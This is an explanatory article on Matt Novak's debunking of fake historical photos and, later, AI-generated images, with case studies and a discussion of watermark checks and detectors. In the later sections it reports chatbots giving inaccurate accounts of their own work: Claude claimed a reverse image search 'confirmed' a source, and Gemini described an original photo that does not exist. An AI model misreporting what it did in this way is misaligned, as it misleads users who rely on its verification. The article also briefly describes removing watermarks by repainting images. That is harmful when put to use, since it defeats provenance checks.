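# Matt Novak's debunking of fake historical photos and AI-generated images

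## Who is Matt Novak, and why did they start debunking viral photos?

Matt Novak is an American journalist who writes about past visions of the future, such as the jetpacks, flying cars and meals in a pill that earlier generations expected to have by now. Since 2013, Novak has also debunked viral photos, mostly for the technology site Gizmodo, by showing that an image or the claim attached to it is false and, where possible, finding out where the image came from. In the early years, Novak dealt largely with old photographs and with newer pictures that people passed off as old. More recently, Novak has also debunked AI-generated images.

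### From old predictions to Gizmodo

Novak's blog, Paleofuture, began as an assignment for a writing class they were taking at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee in January 2007. Their interest in the subject predated the class. In *What the future didn't bring*, Novak reposted a newspaper profile in which they recalled a childhood visit to EPCOT, the Disney park devoted to the world of tomorrow, which by the 1980s "already looked dated".

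*Future shock*, UWM's profile of its former student, reports that Novak's blog drew 30,000 hits in its first two weeks. Novak attributed this to nobody else covering the topic. The blog earned nothing for years, and Novak kept it going while working 60 to 70 hours a week until Smithsonian magazine took it on in 2011. That arrangement, along with columns for BBC Future and other outlets, allowed Novak to leave a marketing job in Minneapolis and write full time.

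Very little of the source material was online. Novak worked from what they called a "dead-tree" collection of magazines, comics, newspaper clippings and books, and borrowed from other people's collections. This was useful preparation for checking old photographs, which often means finding the print or archive record for a picture that has lost its caption.

Novak moved the Paleofuture blog from Smithsonian to Gizmodo in 2013. In *The Paleofuture Blog Has Moved to Gizmodo*, Novak told Smithsonian's readers to expect the same blog with the same sole author. In an introduction for Gizmodo's readers, Novak argued that past visions of the future give the most honest look at a generation's "greatest hopes and darkest fears", but didn't mention fake photos. Novak began debunking those at the end of the year, prompted by a new kind of Twitter account.

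### The history-picture accounts

History-picture accounts post old photos with short captions to gain followers, often without sources. The best known, @HistoryInPics, started in July 2013, and imitators followed so fast that the accounts became hard to tell apart. In *Snapshots of History*, an article for the online magazine Slate, Rebecca Onion (2014) counted 14 accounts with some variant of the name, four of which claimed to be "THE ORIGINAL". The accounts reused one another's material and kept to a narrow range of subjects: the Kennedys, the Beatles, film stars, women in miniskirts, and concentration-camp survivors.

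The accounts had enormous audiences. @HistoryInPics had 1.02 million followers when Onion wrote in February 2014, compared with about 756,000 for Slate and 9,000 for the history feed Onion ran there. By April, the American Historical Association (2014) put the accounts' combined following at more than 5 million, though this counted people once for each account they followed. The average @HistoryInPics tweet drew about 1,600 retweets, compared with about a dozen for Vanity Fair, which had slightly more followers.

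Alexis Madrigal, a technology writer at The Atlantic, found that @HistoryInPics was run by Xavier Di Petta, a 17-year-old in a small Australian town, and Kyle Cameron, a 19-year-old student in Hawaii. They had met on YouTube at 13 and 15, and had since built channels that earned advertising money and Facebook pages that they sold. One of those pages, "Long romantic walks to the fridge", had more than 10 million likes. Madrigal reported that Di Petta's company could bring in 50,000 Australian dollars a month, about 43,800 US dollars at the time.

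The figure of up to $50,000 a month probably wasn't income from old photographs. Gizmodo's *Viral Sensation @HistoryInPics Is Run By Two Teens* attributes it to a Sydney Morning Herald profile from 2012, a year before @HistoryInPics existed. The money seems to have come from the wider trade in pages and accounts. The American Historical Association described advertising on the history feed as something the owners were still working towards. In early 2014 they had a very large audience, which they had built at little expense because they neither paid for photographs nor researched what they showed.

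Historians and librarians disliked nearly everything about this. Their most obvious complaint was about credit. Onion went through a week of tweets from each of the four biggest accounts and counted how many pictures had a date, even one as vague as "1960s", and how many had any attribution.

| Account | Pictures with a date | Pictures with any attribution |
|---|---|---|
| @OldHistoryPics | 33% | 0% |
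| @HistoryInPics | 54% | 5% |
| @HistoricalPics | 48% | 5% |
| @History_Pics | 84% | 24% |

One week per account is a small sample, and @HistoryInPics began to give credit more often after Madrigal's article appeared. But @History_Pics dated most of its pictures under the same length limit as the other accounts, which suggests that they left information out for lack of effort.

Onion cared more about lost context. When Hiroo Onoda died in January 2014, several accounts posted a photograph of the Japanese officer, who had hidden in the Philippine jungle for some 30 years, still fighting a war that had ended. With only a caption, his story seems like a curiosity, and readers would not have learned that Onoda and the men with him killed around 30 Filipino villagers in those years. Nobody behind the accounts answered readers' questions in the weeks Onion surveyed. Readers of @HistoricalPics who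 wanted to know Onoda's name got it from other readers.

Sarah Werner, who worked on digital media at the Folger Shakespeare Library, wrote the angriest and most widely shared of the criticisms. "History is not a toy," Werner wrote. Werner was most upset that librarians and historians, whose work depends on attribution and accuracy, were retweeting the pictures too.

The accounts had defenders. Di Petta told the website BroBible, in *How Two Young Bros Used Photos Of Andre The Giant*, that education was "a main focus". A commenter on Werner's post made a better case, writing that people follow such feeds for fun and that fun is how an interest in history starts. Anyone who wants more can run a reverse image search, which finds where copies of a picture have appeared online.

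The defence looks weak at that last step. Onion's reverse image searches on the accounts' photos tended to turn up retweets and more copies without context on sites such as Imgur, Tumblr and Reddit. Another of Werner's commenters suggested that this happens because search engines favour popular pages, so a viral copy with no link to its source pushes the library's or archive's copy further down the results. If that is right, the accounts were making it harder to check the pictures they had made people curious about.

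Vanessa Varin, writing for the American Historical Association, shared the objections, but she concluded from the follower counts that the public wanted history in its feeds and that it was up to others to supply it responsibly.

### What Novak added, and why

Most of these critics wrote about credit, context and copyright, while Novak checked whether the pictures were accurate. When Onion, Werner and the American Historical Association complained about inaccuracy, they all used examples that Novak had debunked in the preceding weeks, such as a photo of a swimming instructor misidentified as the inventor Nikola Tesla. Without his work, they would have had only a general suspicion of unsourced photos to support that complaint.

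The accounts kept giving Novak material to debunk. A parody account, @AhistoricalPics, posted pictures with absurd captions, including a photo of modern re-enactors with a tank that it labeled as American Civil War soldiers. Gizmodo (2014) reported in its review of the year's fakes that @HistoryInPix, one of the biggest accounts of the kind being parodied, took the picture and posted it as genuine.

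Novak explained the motive to the journalism institute Poynter (2014) that April. The debunking grew out of the blog, which covered past visions of the future and so involved looking at a lot of idealised images. Novak had become interested in "how we can both romanticize the past and also judge it so harshly", and the history-picture accounts encouraged both habits. Novak thought a popular fake of President Theodore Roosevelt riding a moose through deep water appealed to the "great man myth" because people wanted to believe that leaders used to be tougher and more manly.

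Other pictures from the series fit this account well. One makes attitudes in 1928 look appalling by showing a small girl in a rubbish bin beneath a sign about disposing of ugly children. The sign in the original photograph reads "Please Keep Off The Grass". Another picture makes the past look appealing instead, with a whisky dispenser supposedly from a 1960s office. Gizmodo (2015) traced the dispenser to a vending-machine exhibition in London in 1960, found no evidence that anyone had used it in an office, and blamed the television series Mad Men for the belief that office workers of the time drank all day.

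Novak's explanation covers only why they began debunking and why the historical fakes appealed to people. The series soon took in anything that was spreading, and many of the fakes had nothing to do with attitudes to the past. Examples include a black lion and the Orion Nebula pasted above some mountains and passed off as the Northern Lights.

Novak's photo debunkings, which appeared roughly once a month, also brought Gizmodo a lot of traffic, with one post passing 700,000 views. Nick Denton, who ran Gizmodo's parent company, Gawker Media, had told staff that readers would eventually prefer "the juicy truth" to a heartwarming hoax. The evidence for that was mixed. Adrienne LaFrance, who wrote a debunking column for Gawker, passed 100,000 views on her first attempt but had not done so again by April 2014. Old photographs may have been a better subject than the week's rumours, because readers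 who had never seen the fake could still enjoy the story behind it.

Novak was one of several people debunking viral photos. Paulo Ordoveza ran the Twitter account @PicPedant, where he called out fake and uncredited images. Novak often credited @PicPedant, along with the space specialist @FakeAstropix and the website Hoax of Fame. Caitlin Dewey had started a weekly column on internet fakes at The Washington Post. Tom Phillips, a British journalist, had tried debunking pictures in real time during Hurricane Sandy in 2012, partly to see whether the work would fit into a newsroom's day, and found that it did.

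### Eighty-six fakes in a year

Gizmodo's yearly round-ups listed 86 debunkings in 2014, 76 in 2015 and 69 in 2016. Of the first 32 entries for 2014, 11 credit the false version to a Twitter account with "History" or "Historical" in its name. Others came from the Daily Mail, the Daily Mirror and Metro, so a few teenagers' feeds were not the only source.

Many of the entries are mislabelled photos, which are genuine but circulate with a false date, place, subject or story. History-picture accounts said a First World War photograph showed a man making death masks for soldiers, but the masks were for living veterans, to cover facial wounds that surgeons could not repair. No one had altered the picture, so checking it for tampering would not have exposed the error.

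A composite is one picture assembled from parts of several. In one that appears to show John Lennon playing guitar with the revolutionary Che Guevara, someone put Guevara's face on the body of Wayne "Tex" Gabriel, the guitarist who was actually there. Software made composites easier to produce, but people had been making them for decades in darkrooms or with scissors and paste. A picture of a supposed double-decker bus race from 1933 is one of these older collages, and the national archive of the Netherlands had openly filed it among its fakes and montages.

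Colourised photos, which are black-and-white photographs with colour added later, are harder to classify as real or fake. In 2006 Rik Hoving coloured a picture of a 1954 car show in Los Angeles, and @HistoryInPics later posted it with his name cropped out. Gizmodo did not call the result a fake, since the cars and the car park were real. But Hoving had chosen the green of a particular car, and viewers had no way of knowing that.

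The subjects changed as the series went on. Gizmodo (2016) still included several false images of Marilyn Monroe, but it also covered a composite of the television host Megyn Kelly with a Saudi prince, which Donald Trump had retweeted while running for president. In 2017, *9 More Viral Photos That Are Totally Fake* on Gizmodo opened with the remark that fakes seemed to be spreading faster than ever. A round-up followed that year.

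The number then dropped to 18 in Gizmodo (2018), even though that list included quotes and videos as well as photos. The site said this was because people had grown numb to fact-checking, not because fakes had become rarer. The totals are best read as a record of what Gizmodo chose to debunk, not of how many false pictures were circulating.

### Leaving Gizmodo and coming back

Gizmodo laid Novak off in January 2023. In a farewell post on the site, Novak described ten years of freedom to "call bullshit in plain language" and conceded that nobody had ever called them unbiased, but hoped readers would see them as accurate and passionate. That description fits the debunkings, which mix archive work with jokes and open contempt for certain politicians.

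Novak went back to Paleofuture.com, which holds the blog's articles from 2007 onwards, and launched Paleofuture+, a paid subscription with extra articles and old films. Paleofuture also had an email newsletter on Substack. These projects returned to the blog's original subject and did not continue the photo debunking. Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists 17 issues in its *Paleofuture Substack* entry, with headlines about a pope who banned the telegraph and a 1910 device for keeping telephone calls private. The Bluesky feed for Novak's *Paleofuture.com* lists about fifty articles up to early 2025, and none of their headlines is about a fake photo or an AI-made image. The closest is a piece on the Euphonia, a speaking machine of the 1840s, which Novak wrote after OpenAI released a talking assistant. Novak later closed Paleofuture+ and refunded its subscribers.

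By February 2024, Novak was again debunking viral photos at Gizmodo. *That Viral Photo of a Man Smoking in McDonald's Was Made With AI* (2024) debunked a picture that appeared to show a customer in 1980s clothes with a cigarette. The picture had more than 21 million views.

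## How did Novak show that an old photo was fake or mislabelled?

Novak usually debunked a composite by finding the photographs that someone had combined, and a mislabelled photo by finding a print or archive record with the original caption. When he couldn't find these sources, he asked someone who knew the subject or checked what people had written at the time.

### Theodore Roosevelt on a moose

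Novak returned several times to the picture of Theodore Roosevelt, US president from 1901 to 1909, riding a moose. In March 2011 the humour site Cracked included it in a list of hard-to-believe old photos that it said were unaltered. The writer insisted that "this picture is real, this scene existed" and dated it to the 1900 presidential campaign, according to the Museum of Hoaxes, a website about famous fakes.

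Heather Cole, the curator of Harvard's Theodore Roosevelt Collection, had been getting a steady trickle of emails about the picture. She answered them in a September 2013 blog post, which *Theodore Roosevelt on a Moose Photo Is Proven a Fake* (angelamontana, 2013) reprinted. She wrote that the picture came from a set of three called "The Race for the White House", made by the photography firm Underwood and Underwood and published in the New York Tribune on 8 September 1912. Roosevelt had left the Republicans and was running for the new Progressive Party, nicknamed the Bull Moose Party. The other two pictures showed President William Howard Taft on an elephant, the Republican mascot, and Woodrow Wilson on the Democrats' donkey.

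Cole then worked out how the firm had made it. Someone had apparently cut Roosevelt out of a photograph of him riding a horse and pasted him onto a swimming moose. The focus and shadows on Roosevelt don't match those on the moose, and a white line, scratched or painted on, imitates the ripple his leg would have made.

Novak's Gizmodo post *That Famous Photo of Teddy Roosevelt Riding a Moose Is Fake* briefly summarizes Cole's finding and links to it. Novak added a close-up of Roosevelt's hands, where the join is easy to see, and told readers they didn't need much more evidence than that.

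The newspaper page is better evidence of a fake than the join, because three candidates on three party mascots can hardly be anything but a joke. A commenter at the Museum of Hoaxes pointed out that photographers of the time often retouched genuine pictures to make the main figure stand out, so scratches and sharper focus prove little by themselves. In OutdoorHub's *Iconic Image of Roosevelt Riding a Moose Deemed Forgery* (2013), Cole said the library had neither the firm's original print nor the photograph of Roosevelt on the horse, so her account of the cutting and pasting is a reconstruction.

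Looking the picture up in an archive could have reinforced the mistake. Google Arts & Culture's *Theodore Roosevelt riding a moose*, the record for the copy in the LIFE photo collection, lists the date as 1900 and doesn't mention that the picture is a collage. Cracked gave the same year, which was 12 years before the Bull Moose Party existed.

In *Teddy Roosevelt on a Moose* (2020), an article for Wired, Rose Eveleth disputes the word "fake". Eveleth argues that Underwood and Underwood wasn't trying to mislead and that most readers in 1912 would have understood the moose as a reference to Roosevelt's party. The set also included a picture of Taft with an elephant, so anyone who believed the moose picture would presumably have had to believe that one too. Only three or four newspapers seem to have printed the set, and Eveleth found no reprint after that September. Eveleth thinks the moose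 picture probably resurfaced on its own after LIFE's collection went online in the 2000s, when jokes about exaggerated manliness were becoming popular.

This objection seems right, because the picture was an open political joke in 1912 and the falsehood came from Cracked, 99 years later. Novak's post explains the mascots, so anyone who read past the headline would have learned where the joke came from. The objection is a bigger problem for people who use the moose to show that photographic deception is a century old, as Eveleth had been about to do in a book, since nobody has shown that the picture deceived anyone at the time.

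### Other old composites

Frank Hurley's pictures are a better example of early deception. Hurley, an Australian photographer, combined separate images into single battle scenes of the First World War, and @HistoryInPics posted one of them as an ordinary photograph. Novak explained in Gizmodo's *9 Fun Facts That Are Total Lies* that the aeroplanes and the battlefield came from different shots. Hurley also staged re-enactments. The pictures got him into trouble, but he argued that cameras of the day were too limited to show what the war was like and that his composites came closer.

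That may justify making such a picture, but it doesn't help a viewer who can't tell that those planes weren't over that battlefield. The moose picture comes with two others that show it is a joke. The only clue Novak could point to in Hurley's photo was a composition that looks too perfect for the middle of a battle.

Novak found a similar case in a photograph of Nikola Tesla, who appears to be sitting among enormous electrical sparks in his Colorado laboratory in 1899. The photograph is a multiple exposure, which combines several separate moments in one image. Gizmodo's *7 (More) Fun Facts That Are Total Lies* cites a 1996 biography by Marc Seifer that describes it as a multiple exposure.

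### Genuine photos with false stories

In 2014 a photo of people picnicking on an empty motorway spread with the claim that it showed the United States during the 1973 oil crisis. The picnic took place during the crisis, but in the Netherlands, where the government banned Sunday driving from 4 November 1973 to 6 January 1974, according to Nehra in *History of Amsterdam*. Novak traced the photo to the Dutch national archive. His Gizmodo article *The Dutch rode horses on their highways during the 1970s oil crisis* showed it alongside other pictures from those Sundays, including one of four men on horseback in Amsterdam.

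People shared another photo, supposedly of economy class on a Pan Am 747 in the 1960s, as proof of how pleasant flying used to be. It shows a mock-up that Boeing built to suggest what the 747 could look like. Novak didn't explain how they knew this, but added that flights in those years were slow and very expensive and that airlines discriminated against people, none of which the nostalgic captions mentioned.

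Sometimes a photo had the right date but a false story. @HistoricalPics claimed that two women had caused a car crash in 1937 by wearing shorts in public for the first time, but the car in the photo has no dent. The City of Toronto Archives confirmed the year to Novak, but said that the photo was staged and that they had earlier pictures of women in shorts.

@HistoricalPics claimed that a photo of women locked in a cangue, a heavy wooden collar used for punishment in China, showed a punishment for witchcraft in 1922. Novak emailed Jamie Carstairs, who worked on a collection of historical photographs of China at the University of Bristol. Carstairs replied that William Saunders had taken the picture between 1870 and 1880, and specialists think that he posed ordinary people from the streets of Shanghai. Carstairs also referred Novak to a 1999 paper in which Regine Thiriez explains why even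 reputable photography books of the 1970s had dated the picture to 1907. As far as Novak could tell, people on the internet had invented the witchcraft claim and the 1922 date.

### New pictures passed off as old

An image supposedly showing a 1954 design for a home computer was made in 2004 for a picture-editing contest on the website Fark. According to the caption, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, had imagined what a home computer would look like in 2004. A genuine design of this kind would have been ideal material for Paleofuture.

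The photo of Marie Curie that @OldPicsArchive posted actually shows Susan Marie Frontczak, an actress who plays Curie in a one-woman show. Paul Schroder took it in 2001 as a publicity picture, and he and Frontczak modelled it on a real portrait from 1912, as PetaPixel's *Widely Used Photo of Marie Curie is Actually of an Actress* (2016) explains. In Gizmodo's *10 More Viral Photos That Are Actually Fake*, Novak credited the discovery to Joe Hanson of the American broadcaster PBS and put photos of the actress and the real Curie side by side so that readers could compare them.

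By then the picture was on postage stamps. Popular Science's *This Famous Image Of Marie Curie Isn't Marie Curie* lists stamps from Mali, Togo, Zambia and Guinea, and PetaPixel adds Guinea-Bissau. Togo's stamp marked the centenary of Curie's 1911 Nobel Prize. Anyone trying to confirm that the photo showed Curie could have found an official stamp that appeared to do so. Frontczak took the resemblance as a compliment, but wasn't happy that people had used her likeness without permission.

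### The mobile phone of 1922

In 2011, Novak debunked a misreading of an old film for Smithsonian magazine. *Eve's Wireless*, a short silent film from 1922, shows two women in a snowy street with a box and an umbrella, one of them holding something to her ear. A spokesman for British Pathé, the archive that owns the film, presented it as an early trial of mobile phone technology and called the box the first flip phone, according to Open Culture's *The World's First Mobile Phone Shown in 1922 Vintage Film* (2011).

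In Smithsonian magazine's *A Mobile Phone From 1922?*, Novak argued that the box is a crystal radio, a simple receiver that needs no battery because it is powered by a long aerial. The women run a wire from the box to a fire hydrant to earth it, and the umbrella holds the aerial. They have an earpiece but no microphone, so they cannot reply. The film then cuts to another woman, who speaks into a microphone and holds it up to a gramophone, so the two in the street are apparently listening to music.

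A title card that calls the box a "portable wireless 'phone" misled people. Novak read American magazines and newspapers of the period and found that "wireless telephone" was a common name for radio. In 1922 a committee at a US government conference recommended saying "radio" instead of "wireless". The magazine Radio Broadcast had used the old term constantly, but had almost abandoned it by July. Learning on Screen's *Eve's Wireless* gives the film's release date as 16 March, before the change. Novak also found a 1910 newspaper picture of an umbrella aerial and a 1922 advertisement for a crystal radio with the same kind of lid.

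These sources are American and Pathé was a British company, so the words might have had a different history in Britain. But Simon Atkins, a former officer in the British Army's Royal Signals, came to much the same conclusion from the equipment alone. Messy Nessy Chic's *Calling on her Cell Phone in 1922* (2016) quotes his letter to Pathé, in which he identified a simple radio, probably a crystal set, with its aerial in the umbrella and its earth connection at the hydrant.

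### When there was no original to find

In January 2015, history-picture accounts were posting a photo that supposedly showed the cult leader Charles Manson as a baby. Novak could find no original and asked Manson's biographer, Jeff Guinn, whose reply Novak printed in Gizmodo's *12 More Viral Photos That Are Actually Fake* (2015). Manson's sister and cousin had shown Guinn their family albums, but the photo wasn't in them, and the face didn't match the baby pictures that Guinn had verified. Guinn very much doubted that it was Manson but allowed that "anything's possible". Novak guessed that the photo had started as a joke on Facebook or Reddit. Nobody identified the baby, so this debunking is less certain than one that finds the original photo.

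Expert opinion could also mislead. @HistoryInPics posted a picture of sweets with swastikas on them, supposedly from Nazi Germany. Nicholas O'Shaughnessy, a London academic who had studied the swastika as a brand, told Novak he had never seen the image but it was "quite possibly genuine", since German businesses of the time had produced plenty of similar kitsch. Novak was ready to call it "probably authentic" until Joe Kname, who investigated photos on Twitter, found that it was a still from a 1983 film, *A Love in Germany*. O'Shaughnessy may well have been right that such sweets existed, but that didn't show where the picture came from. Novak told readers about the near-mistake.

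Archive labels could be wrong too. People shared a 1942 photo of a bomb exploding on the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise and claimed that the blast had killed the photographer. A photographer did die on the ship that day, but he hadn't taken this picture. The error apparently came from the US military's label. Novak made smaller mistakes himself. Gizmodo's *30 Viral Fakes That Defined the 2010s* describes Taft as Roosevelt's former vice president, but he had been secretary of war.

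Other people did much of the tracing, and Novak credited them. A debunker called Hoaxeye traced a supposed picture of Marilyn Monroe with Elizabeth Taylor to two photographs, one of Taylor taken by Mark Kauffman in 1948 and one of Monroe taken by Ed Clark in 1950. The fact-checking site Snopes had already explained a picture of the pyramids under snow. Novak contacted the archives about the Toronto and Shanghai photos, and did more of the research on those photos and on the 1922 film.

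### The fakes that came back

Debunking a picture didn't stop people from posting it again. On 1 July 2014, nine months after Cole's post, Cracked tweeted that Roosevelt had "forded a river on mooseback", and Novak debunked the moose picture again on Gizmodo. People were still sharing it on Facebook as a real photo in February 2022, when Atienza (2022) checked it again in *Did Theodore Roosevelt Ride A Moose Through Water In 1912?*.

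A fake picture of a shark swimming along a flooded motorway appeared during Hurricane Irene in 2011, Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Hurricane Harvey in 2017. Novak traced the shark to a photograph by Thomas P. Peschak in a 2005 issue of the magazine Africa Geographic. Someone had inserted the shark into a flood scene. Novak thought more people recognised the fake as the decade went on, but that there was "always a new group to fool".

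In January 2016 Gizmodo explained that a "frozen spider web" was an ice sculpture at Helsinki Zoo. By the 24th, Novak had added that people were now passing it off as a product of the US East Coast blizzard.

Even a post that included the correction could repeat the error. The Messy Nessy Chic post, published five years after Novak's article, quotes Atkins on the crystal radio but has "Cell Phone" in its headline and describes mobile phone technology as "being tested" in 1922.

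Some fakes did become less common over time. When Novak started Paleofuture in 2007, well-meaning readers sent in the picture of the 1954 home computer nearly every week. By late 2013 Novak believed that most people knew it was a fake, though it still turned up now and then. That is only Novak's impression, and the picture may have appeared less often because people had grown tired of it.

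## How did AI image generators change the checking?

An AI image generator produces a picture from a written description instead of pasting photographs together, as the makers of the old composites did. Checkers therefore have no source photograph, like the magazine shark, to compare with the fake.

The evidence that remains is usually weaker. A checker can look for mistakes in the picture and find out whether anyone published it before it went viral. Some AI tools also add an invisible watermark to their images, which a checker can detect later. Novak has used all of these methods, but they often haven't given him the certainty that an original photograph would.

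### The man smoking in McDonald's

In the February 2024 Gizmodo article on the McDonald's smoker, Novak began with the man's left hand, which is far too long and has no visible wrist. The lettering on the red cup imitates Coca-Cola's but spells nothing, and a sign in the corner seems to read "Modlidani". The man appears bare-chested under a denim vest, yet has the sleeves of a white T-shirt. The box of fries has a straw sticking out of it and is mostly yellow, although McDonald's has typically used red.

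Ten years earlier, Novak might have checked a detail like the colour of the box in a supposed photo from the 1980s. Most of the other details are mistakes by the image generator, and they help a checker only while generators keep making them.

Novak missed all of this at first, writing that they "didn't even give it a second thought" when the picture appeared on X. They suggested that people look less closely at a picture when little depends on it. Frank J. Fleming, a former writer for the satirical site the Babylon Bee, had similarly said on X that the mistakes are away from the focus of the picture and that nobody expects a trick about a man with a cigarette. The scene itself was plausible, since some McDonald's restaurants did once allow smoking.

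Novak compared the case to a picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer coat, which spread in March 2023. Poynter (2023) reported that the picture fooled nearly half of the 240,000 people who answered an online poll by the science influencer Hank Green. Poynter's writer also missed the mangled hands while scrolling. AI images of Donald Trump being arrested had spread the week before and fooled fewer people, which fits Novak's explanation. But the arrest of a former president would have been the top story on every news site, so people could dismiss those images without studying them.

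Forbes traced the picture of the Pope in a puffer coat to a Reddit forum for users of the image generator Midjourney, according to HuffPost. Snopes reported that the post was a gallery with four views of the Pope in the coat. The fact-checking team VERIFY found the same post with a reverse image search, according to KING 5's *Image of Pope Francis in a white puffer coat*. VERIFY also found that the Associated Press, which regularly photographs the Pope's appearances, had no public pictures of him from that day.

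A first posting like that is almost as good as an archive record, because the person who made the picture posted it in a forum for AI images. Someone trying to deceive people would have no reason to post it there.

### The supposed photo of Welles Crowther

Welles Crowther, a 24-year-old equities trader and volunteer firefighter, helped save at least a dozen people in the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001, and died when the South Tower collapsed. Witnesses remembered him by his red bandana. A picture that appeared to show the rescue went viral in September 2026, the week Trump awarded him the Presidential Medal of Freedom.

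For *Never Forget, AI Slop Is Polluting 9/11 History on the Internet* (2026), Novak asked several AI chatbots about the picture. ChatGPT answered that it "very likely is not AI-generated" and appeared to be a genuine historical photograph. Grok, the chatbot on X, called it a well-known photograph of the attacks and said it might be fake only when pressed. Anthropic's Claude said it was a photo of a re-enactment. When Novak asked for a reverse image search, Claude replied that the search had "confirmed" the picture came from a documentary or something similar.

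Novak asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, whether the picture had SynthID, the watermark that Google adds to its AI images. Gemini replied that it couldn't check, although Google had added that feature in 2025. After Novak objected, it said it had found no watermark. Google's AI overview, the generated summary shown with search results, identified the picture as a scene from a 1999 television miniseries about an earthquake.

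Only Gemini's last answer could have been correct, and it didn't show whether another company's tool had made the picture. Grok's reversal isn't much use either, since a chatbot that changes its answer when challenged might do the same about a real photograph.

Novak relied on other evidence. There are no known photos of Crowther at work that day. A 2017 documentary, *Man in Red Bandana*, briefly shows an actor recreating the rescue, but the actor wears a white T-shirt and the man in the viral picture wears a button-up shirt and tie. Reverse image searches suggested that nobody had published the picture before that week.

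The search result wouldn't have been enough on its own, because a real photograph can go unpublished for 25 years. But anyone who found a real photo of Crowther's rescue would have had strong reason to say where it came from. Novak also argued more simply that "anyone can tell" the picture is AI just by looking at it, but that claim is harder to defend.

### Two fakes of Trump and an aide

Novak wrote two articles, in September and December 2026, about different pictures that supposedly showed Trump kissing Natalie Harp, an aide, on a golf course. The September picture, which the December article refers to as "another image", hid most of the woman's face.

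In *That Photo of Donald Trump Kissing Natalie Harp Has One Big Problem* (2026), Novak again tried the chatbots first. Claude listed signs that the September picture was real, including hands that were "anatomically consistent". ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot gave similar answers. Gemini found no SynthID watermark but did not rule out that the picture was AI-generated. Novak then enlarged the woman's hand and counted what appeared to be six fingers.

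This would have settled the matter if a blurrier copy had not also been circulating. Someone could have sharpened a real, low-resolution photo with software that added a finger. Novak thought it more likely that people had blurred the sharp version to hide its mistakes, since digital cameras have no need to produce pixelated pictures. That reason is fairly weak, because screenshots and reposting degrade real photos all the time. Novak was suitably cautious in concluding that the photo "probably isn't real".

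For the December pictures, Novak used AI image detectors, which estimate from the picture itself whether AI made it. *That's Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?* (2026) reports that ZeroGPT, one of the first Google results for checking an image, rated the supposed picture of Harp "93% real". Imagedetector.com also rated it real, with "high" confidence. But SynthID.com, a Google site that checks for watermarks, found one from OpenAI's tools.

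Sharp and pixelated versions of this picture were also circulating, and both had the watermark, which survived editing in Photoshop. Novak did not treat the watermark as proof. Novak compared the woman with a real photo of Harp, concluded that she was someone else, and pointed out that no reliable source had other evidence of the scene. Novak called the images "almost certainly fake".

### What a watermark check can prove

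Google launched its SynthID watermark in 2023, but ordinary users could not check a picture for it until late 2025, when Google added a checker to Gemini. On 7 October 2026 Google opened SynthID.com to everyone, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. The site detects watermarks from Google, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that Apple is due to follow.

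Novak made a fake in Gemini and used it to test the site on the day it opened. It showed Trump and Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, on a golf course with Grimace, the purple McDonald's mascot. Novak also uploaded the picture to Gemini, which correctly reported that AI had generated or edited it, according to *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (2026). The chatbot added that the original photograph, without Grimace, was taken in March 2024 at Trump's golf club in West Palm Beach. No such photograph seems to exist. When Novak asked to see it, Gemini linked to a Facebook post of the two men shaking hands.

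This mistake is worse than it may appear because someone who trusted the answer would have removed the mascot from the story but left in a meeting that never took place.

Novak made another version with Grok, whose images SynthID.com can't recognise. The site found no watermark and correctly called it "unlikely" that a partner's tool had made the picture. It also warned that the picture might have come from another company's tool, or from a partner's tool before that partner adopted SynthID. Novak worried that people would skip the warning and take the result to mean the picture was real.

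Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) explain in *Can You Trust What You See?* that someone can also remove a watermark by running the image through a second AI model on their own computer. The model repaints the image slightly, which removes the signal without a visible change. Generators that people run on their own machines don't have to add a watermark at all.

A positive result is more informative, though people have inferred too much from it. On 28 November 2026 the congressman Ro Khanna posted a photo of himself watching football with his father. People on X found a watermark, and users attached a note to the post calling the image AI-generated, "as confirmed by OpenAI's official verification tool". The photo was real. Khanna explained that he had used AI to blur some framed family pictures in the background, and posted a version with plain white boxes over them. The checkers did not flag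 that version.

*Don't Be Like Ro Khanna* (2026) explains that an AI chatbot may put its watermark on the whole image even when the edit is small. So Simons's claim that a SynthID watermark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file is too strong. Anyone who wanted to discredit a real photo could presumably add a watermark to it on purpose.

Some edits are harder to judge. Earlier that month Olivia Reingold, a reporter for The Free Press, posted a photo of a woman in designer clothes at a Democratic candidate's election-night party. A journalist at Vanity Fair noticed that details of the Chanel bag and Valentino shoes didn't match the real products, and SynthID.com found a watermark. Reingold replied that ChatGPT had only brightened and sharpened the picture. If so, the woman was real, but the software may have altered the items Reingold was pointing out.

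| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID.com finds a watermark | A partner company's AI tool made or edited the picture | Whether the scene happened, as it did in Khanna's photo |
| SynthID.com finds no watermark | The partners' current tools probably didn't make the picture | Whether another tool made it, as Grok did in Novak's test, or someone removed the watermark |
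| A detector such as ZeroGPT calls the picture real | Very little | Nearly everything: ZeroGPT gave "93% real" to a picture with an OpenAI watermark |

### Can anyone tell by looking?

Novak's remark about the Crowther picture is hard to reconcile with the McDonald's article, in which a professional debunker looked at an AI image and noticed nothing wrong. Four days after the remark, Novak wrote that it is sometimes impossible to say definitively whether an image is real.

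The remark could still be true of that one picture. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants recognised AI images 76% of the time and real photographs 74% of the time. Accuracy for individual AI images ranged from 32% to 99%, so some fakes are obvious to nearly everyone. Novak didn't test whether the Crowther picture was one of them, and already knew that no photos of the rescue existed.

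How well people can spot AI-generated images depends heavily on the pictures. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) tested 165 users on 120 difficult images, and they got 54% right, barely better than guessing. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) reports a much higher accuracy of 85.2% among 1,664 adults who judged portraits, half of them real and half from two generators available in July 2025. Faces may be easier to judge than most subjects because people are so used to looking at them.

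Images from newer generators are harder to spot. Tan and colleagues showed 136 people without forensic training real and AI pictures of the kind people submit in small legal disputes, such as damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. The participants were right 64.8% of the time. They caught 93% of the fakes from the weakest of six generators, but only 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, which is no better than chance. The Crowther picture may have been obvious because of the tool its maker happened to use.

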